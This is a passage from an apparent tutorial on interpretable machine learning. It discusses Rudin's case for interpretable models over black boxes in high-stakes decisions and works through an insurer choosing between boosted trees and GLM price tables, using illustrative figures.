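A replacement built from a black box has to justify the detour. Rudin argues that when features are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well after careful preparation of the data. One of her examples is a rule list from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best possible list for a given penalty on each rule. The list predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of three conditions holds:

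- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- a person with more than three prior offenses

This list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about complex machine learning models. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

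Her work on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct errors in the data and improve the features, which led to significantly better predictions. This is a single project, but it shows an advantage of readable models that benchmarks on fixed datasets cannot measure.

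Other results are mixed. In the SAFE benchmark, a tuned boosted model clearly beat plain logistic regression on the electricity data but not on the credit data. In Luteijn and colleagues' mortality study, a GAM built without a black box achieved 83% of XGBoost's improvement over the standard mortality table on the random test set, and XGBoost was useful mainly for finding the interactions the GAM had missed. Rudin also accepts using black boxes to find out what accuracy is possible.

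She proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Analysts should make this comparison even when the law doesn't require it. The interpretable model should include interactions and well-chosen groups, so that the black box isn't compared only with a weak alternative.

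### The insurer's decision

The insurer from the opening example wants a price table, so it is considering replacing its boosted model with a simpler one. The GLM from maidrr matched the boosted model almost perfectly on the insurer's policies, but fidelity alone does not justify the replacement. The insurer still needs to test the GLM's accuracy on policies not used in the fitting.

If the insurer sells in the EU, it first has to remove sex from the price table. To do this, it should retrain the boosted model without sex, form the groups again and refit the GLM. Deleting the column is not enough, because the black box used sex when it produced the curves used to form the groups. If the other groups stay the same, the table shrinks from 96 rows to 48.

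Next, it sets aside the most recent year of policies and fits three models to the earlier years: the boosted trees, the maidrr GLM, and a GLM whose groups and interactions an actuary chose without using the trees. Suppose the models reduce the deviance on the most recent year by these invented amounts, compared with a model that predicts the same claim rate for everyone.

| Model | Reduction in deviance |
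|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 2.00% |
| maidrr GLM | 1.95% |
| Actuary's GLM | 1.80% |

The maidrr GLM keeps 97.5% of the boosted trees' advantage over the constant model, and the actuary's GLM keeps 90%. The insurer should resample the policies to check whether the difference between the two GLMs could be due to chance. If it could, the actuary's GLM is the better choice because it is easier to maintain.

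The insurer then looks for groups of drivers for whom the maidrr GLM and the trees give different predictions. Suppose the trees predict 10 claims per 100 policies for one group and the GLM predicts 9. If the average claim costs €2,000 and the trees are right, premiums based on the GLM are €20 too low per policy. With 5,000 such policies, the insurer loses €100,000 a year. If the GLM is right, premiums based on the trees would have been €20 too high.

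Recorded claims can help decide which model is right. For 5,000 policies, the two models predict 500 and 450 claims, with a standard deviation of about 22, so one year of claims will usually favor the better model. For 500 policies, they predict 50 and 45 claims, with a standard deviation of about 7. The difference is then too small for one year of claims to show which model is right, so the insurer needs several years of data or an actuary's judgment.

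If no large group shows a serious error, the insurer should adopt the maidrr GLM and file the table as its pricing model, not as an explanation of the trees. It can keep the trees as a benchmark for later updates.

If the trees are worth the extra documentation, the insurer should file them and use them to set prices. It can still give the regulator the GLM as an overview, along with the GLM's fidelity for each group. But it should use the GLM to explain a customer's price only if the two models' predictions for that customer are close and changing the features the GLM ignores barely changes the trees' prediction.
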